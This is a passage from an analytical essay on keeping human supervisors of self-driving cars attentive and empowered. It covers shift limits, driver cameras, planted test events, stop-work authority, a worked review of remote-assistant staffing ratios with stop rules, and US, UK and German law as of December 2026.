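A limit on hours counters the pressure to meet mileage targets by having each employee work longer shifts. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited employees to four hours in the seat, with a break after two. This probably did more to prevent tiredness than to prevent the vigilance decrement, which can set in within half an hour.

A shorter shift would not have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor, and the driver had been supervising the car for only about 19 minutes.

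The evidence for breaks is better in trucking. Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech recorded truck drivers at work and reported in 2011 that a break reduced the rate of crashes, near misses and similar events in the next hour by roughly 30 to 50%. But those drivers were steering, and a break may have a larger or smaller effect on someone who only watches.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists a fatigue management programme for vehicle operators among the company's safety practices but does not describe it. In 2022 Waymo published a fuller framework for preventing fatigue, monitoring drivers for it and responding when it appears. The framework is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many fewer hazards Waymo's drivers miss as a result.

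Shift limits usually weaken through exceptions. A manager short of staff before a launch approves one extra hour, and the extra hour becomes normal. A company can also comply with a limit on time in the driver's seat by moving the driver to the passenger seat for the rest of the shift, which changes the driver's task but doesn't provide rest.

### Cameras and planted events

A camera that watches the driver's eyes counters complacency by warning drivers as soon as their attention drifts, but whether it changes their behaviour depends on how supervisors follow up. In a 2017 study, Bell and colleagues tested in-vehicle monitoring on commercial drivers. Some drivers got only a warning light when they drove riskily, while others also had coaching sessions in which a supervisor reviewed the video with them. The light alone worked no better than no feedback, but the light and coaching together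 reduced risky driving.

Coaching costs more than cameras, so a company looking for savings is likely to cut coaching first. The cameras would keep recording, and an auditor who only counted cameras would find nothing wrong. Drivers also adapt to monitoring, as the Tesla trial and the Tempe crash showed.

Planted events address a different weakness, which is that people watching rarely find anything. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find rare ones afterwards. Many airports apply the same principle by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

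Showing remote assistants a recorded school bus every few hours gives them a reason to keep looking for real ones. This becomes less effective as staff learn to recognise the recordings, perhaps because the picture is slightly sharper or they always appear at the start of a shift. Similarly, safety drivers tested with a lamp on the windscreen may become very good at spotting the lamp without getting better at spotting people.

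### Who can stop the work

Measures in the car depend on managers who will pay for them. A safety department can argue for that money only if the people running the car's launch do not control its budget. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office. NASA created one, but its safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they oversaw. After *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing another seven people, investigators concluded that this arrangement had not met the commission's intent. They recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

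A department can be independent on the organisation chart but not in practice. In a robotaxi company, the safety manager's independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether their bonus is tied to the launch date.

Giving any worker the authority to stop testing counters deadline pressure when a delay is most expensive. It also reduces the personal consequences of calling an unnecessary stop, which should make workers willing to act on weaker suspicions. But workers may not use the authority, because stopping is expensive and visible, and nobody is thanked for an accident that didn't happen. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon rig had the right to stop the job, but nobody did so in time to prevent the 2010 Macondo well blowout.

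The right to ask for a stop is much weaker than the right to order one. After a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company's engineers asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet, and the leaders decided against it. Under a stronger rule, a worker's stop takes effect at once and a manager has to sign to restart. Since a right that nobody exercises tends to lapse, the company can hold drills in which a worker stops a test and everyone sees whether the managers follow the policy.

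Protected reporting is for workers who notice a less urgent problem and fear punishment for mentioning it. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to do so. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system has collected a huge number of reports, but nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because there was no comparable group of pilots without it. The reports also cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary.

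A safety management system (SMS) is supposed to coordinate these measures. In 2021, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published advice on adapting an SMS for testing automated vehicles. The best evidence that SMSs work comes from a 2012 review by Matthew Thomas for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. It found that organisations with an SMS seemed to have fewer accidents in several high-risk industries, but that good studies were scarce and did not show which parts of the system mattered most.

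Dekker and Pitzer describe research by Hallowell and Gambatese that ranked the parts of construction safety programmes. Support from senior managers, careful selection of subcontractors and employee involvement ranked high. Hazard analyses and inspections came in the middle, and written policies, record-keeping and incident investigations near the bottom. The ranking was based on expert judgement rather than accident rates, but it suggests that a company whose SMS consists mainly of written policies and records, the easiest parts to show an auditor, is relying on some of the least effective ones.

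### A review before each assistant takes twice as many cars

Requiring a formal review before removing any supervisor makes it harder for the number of cars per supervisor to creep up in small, separate steps. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a company has 800 cars in service and 40 remote assistants on duty, one for every 20 cars. It wants to move to one for every 40, which would eliminate 20 posts staffed around the clock, or about 84 full-time jobs.

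The review starts with interviews and a few days of observation to find out what the assistants do. They might, for example, scan the map between requests for cars that have stopped without calling for help. If so, halving the staff will remove most of that scanning, and the company has to either have the software take it over or show that the scanning never found anything.

Then the company has to show that cars need less help. When it wrote its safety case, each car made one request an hour, and each request took 90 seconds. Cars now make 0.4 requests an hour, which still take 90 seconds. On an ordinary day, the proposed staffing looks comfortable, but a power cut that quadruples the number of requests is another matter:

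| | 40 assistants | 20 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time busy on an ordinary day | 20% | 40% |
| Requests they can answer per hour | 1,600 | 800 |
| Requests per hour in a large power cut | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Growth of the queue every ten minutes | No lasting queue | 80 cars |

The company could keep 20 trained people on call who can log in within ten minutes. By then 80 cars would be waiting, and the on-call staff and the other 20 assistants would clear the queue in about 15 minutes. If the on-call staff took half an hour to log in, 240 cars would be waiting, and clearing the queue would take another 45 minutes. The review should approve the new ratio only if the company has tested the on-call staff's response time or has a plan to take cars off the road.

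The company then runs an eight-week trial. Half the cars stay at one assistant per 20 cars, and the other half move to one per 40. The company randomly assigns staff to the two groups each shift, because volunteers might be the fastest or most confident. Both groups use the same software, so an update in the fourth week cannot make the new staffing look better than it is. Each week, the company mixes 250 recorded scenes with known answers into each group's requests.

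It also decides when to stop before the trial begins:

- Assistants normally get 2% of the recorded scenes wrong, or about 5 in 250. The trial stops if the group with more cars gets 12 or more wrong in a week.
- It stops if the slowest 1% of requests wait longer than a minute on two days in a row.
- It stops at once if a wrong or late answer leads a car into danger.

If the error rate has not changed, the limit of 12 will cause a false alarm in about 4% of such trials. If it has doubled to 4%, the chance of an alarm is about 30% in any one week and about 94% over eight weeks. The manager on duty can stop the trial without asking anyone, and the assistants who would restore the old ratio stay in the building throughout.

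Eight quiet weeks will show little about what would happen in a power cut, so the company also needs to run a drill that replays the requests from an earlier power cut at full speed. A safety manager who gains nothing from the savings then makes the decision and records any objections from the assistants.

The company must still be able to reverse the decision after making it, so it keeps the displaced staff certified for six months, perhaps in other jobs. Approval expires after a year, or sooner if the fleet grows past 1,200 cars or enters a new city. Anyone who later proposes one assistant for every 50 cars must start from the original safety case, not merely show that one for every 40 went well. Alaska Airlines skipped this step as it extended its greasing intervals.

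Reviews become less rigorous when they always end in approval. A company that has approved a dozen changes and refused none should ask an outsider to examine a few of them, even though its managers may have proposed only safe changes.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No rule in the four jurisdictions below sets a number of cars per remote assistant, and much of the law on remote staff is very new or not yet in force.

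| | In force | Passed or proposed, but not in force | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV rules of April 2026 on testing and commercial service | SB 1246, passed and due to take effect in July 2028 | None needed for a permit beyond recognised standards |
| United States, federal | NHTSA's order to report crashes | Draft SELF DRIVE Act, AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | NHTSA's technical guidance, SAE J3018, consortium documents |
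| United Kingdom | Existing road traffic law | Much of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Code of practice for trials |
| Germany | Autonomous driving law of 2021, remote driving ordinance of 2025 | | |

California regulates remote staff in more detail than any other American authority discussed here. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft of the testing rules, requires a company to explain how it determines the number of assistants it needs at a given time. Assistants may answer only the types of request they are trained and certified to handle. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the department has adopted, also applies the remote-staff rules to commercial services.

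The draft requires companies to assess fatigue among remote drivers but not among remote assistants. Safety drivers must have a good recent driving record and training that includes recovery from hazardous situations. The sections on safety drivers limit working hours only in heavy vehicles, and they do not require a second crew member or a cabin camera. A company could therefore return to using a single driver on a ten-hour shift in a test car without violating those sections. The company must file incident reports, but it does not have to include how closely anyone was watching.

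The DMV can also restrict a service before an investigation ends. On 17 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Under the draft rules, that term applies only to a condition likely to lead to severe injury before an investigation can finish. A restriction on one type of road is milder than the suspension Cruise received, so a regulator may be willing to use it sooner.

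California came close to requiring a fixed staffing ratio. The California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes an early version of the bill that required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. A later legislative analysis lists an amendment that loosened this to one for every five. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no ratio in its summary of the final law. It says companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. This requirement covers network connections, so a company could have capacity for 500 sessions but only 50 people to conduct them.

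From July 2028, the law will also require remote drivers to work in the United States and companies to send technicians promptly to crashes and other incidents. Companies must give the DMV quarterly data on how quickly they respond, and the DMV must publish summaries. Moon (2026) reported in October, in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, that the state will also penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

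The US had no federal safety standards specific to automated vehicles in February 2026, according to Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026). In March, NHTSA announced new technical guidance and proposed changes to its vehicle standards, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*. A 2021 NHTSA order does require developers to report crashes.

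FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would replace that order with a national database. The draft would also override many state restrictions and stop states from demanding crash reports that the database already covers. Depending on the final wording, the law could weaken California's rules on remote staff without replacing them. A separate bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

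Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he would soon introduce a bill on where remote assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. The announcement did not mention a limit on how many vehicles each assistant could handle. He appears not to have introduced the bill by December.

Under Britain's code of practice for trials, a driver or safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, should be ready and able to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make licensed operators responsible for vehicles that have nobody on board in charge. The Act also criminalises withholding or falsifying certain safety information, which would matter in a case like Cruise's. The government planned to allow driverless passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

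Since 2021, German law has required a driverless vehicle to have a remote "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The law does not require the supervisor to watch continuously, and it does not limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. The vehicle's keeper must store data on interventions and near misses, which the Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand. These data help detect drift because near misses are much more common than crashes. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has also allowed remote driving for a five-year trial period.

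### Paperwork in place of judgement

Dekker and Pitzer doubt that procedures control risk the way companies suppose. A completed audit or safety case can become what they call a "fantasy document", which describes a stable operation that no longer exists. They also cite studies of nuclear plants and other dangerous workplaces where experienced workers kept operations safe by adapting instructions to the situation. A safety driver who has to fill in a form before refusing an unsafe route may drive it instead.

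They are right about many documents, such as a "we put safety first" policy, which nobody can check against what happens on the road. A limit of 12 wrong answers in 250 can be breached on a specific day, and someone then has to act. Any piece of paperwork should be judged by whether it has ever changed what the company did.

But experienced people also adapt to pressure to launch, as Rasmussen's model predicts. The sensible policy is to let workers be more cautious than the rules but require a review before anyone is less cautious.

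### Ratios that keep people with nothing to do

Senator Dave Cortese, who introduced SB 1246, argued that the law should set the right ratio of remote operators to driverless cars because the operator is the nearest human to the car, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that such mandates were arbitrary.

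The ratios in the bill do look hard to justify. If they had applied to all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles in February 2026, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty at one person to three vehicles, or 600 at one to five, compared with about 70. At the request rate in the staffing example above, someone supervising five cars would handle two requests an hour, which would take three minutes in total. The rest of the hour would resemble Mackworth's clock test, so the extra staff might get bored and add little.

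Some supporters of supervision also have jobs to protect. The Teamsters union is suing the California DMV over its rules for driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Neither the union's interest in keeping people employed nor a company's interest in cutting wages makes its position on safety wrong.

An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting, but must rely on the company's own data to check workload. A regulator could combine the two by setting a cautious default, say one assistant per 20 cars in service, and letting a company assign more cars per assistant after a review like the one above. The regulator would need to check errors as well as waiting times.

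### The cost of waiting

If Waymo's cars really have about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a slow review can lead to more injuries. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reported that the company's chief safety officer made a similar claim about crash rates to senators in February 2026. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every five million miles, and a review delays an extra million driverless miles a week for three months. Human drivers covering those 13 million miles would have 2.6 serious crashes and the driverless cars 0.26, so the delay would result in more than two additional serious crashes.

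This is a strong argument against pointless delay, but it applies to some decisions more than others. A company can put more cars on the road while it reviews a staffing ratio, as long as it pays for enough assistants in the meantime. Filling the 20 disputed desks during the eight-week trial would take about 27,000 hours of work, or roughly $800,000 at $30 an hour. If the company can find the staff, the review would add to its wage bill without causing deaths by delaying deployment.

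Waymo's crash record is good evidence that expanding the same service would be safe, but much weaker evidence that the service would be safe with half as many assistants.

The argument is weakest for a developer whose cars are not yet safer than human drivers. Uber's test cars still needed frequent intervention in early 2018, and keeping two people in each car for another year would not have made the public less safe.
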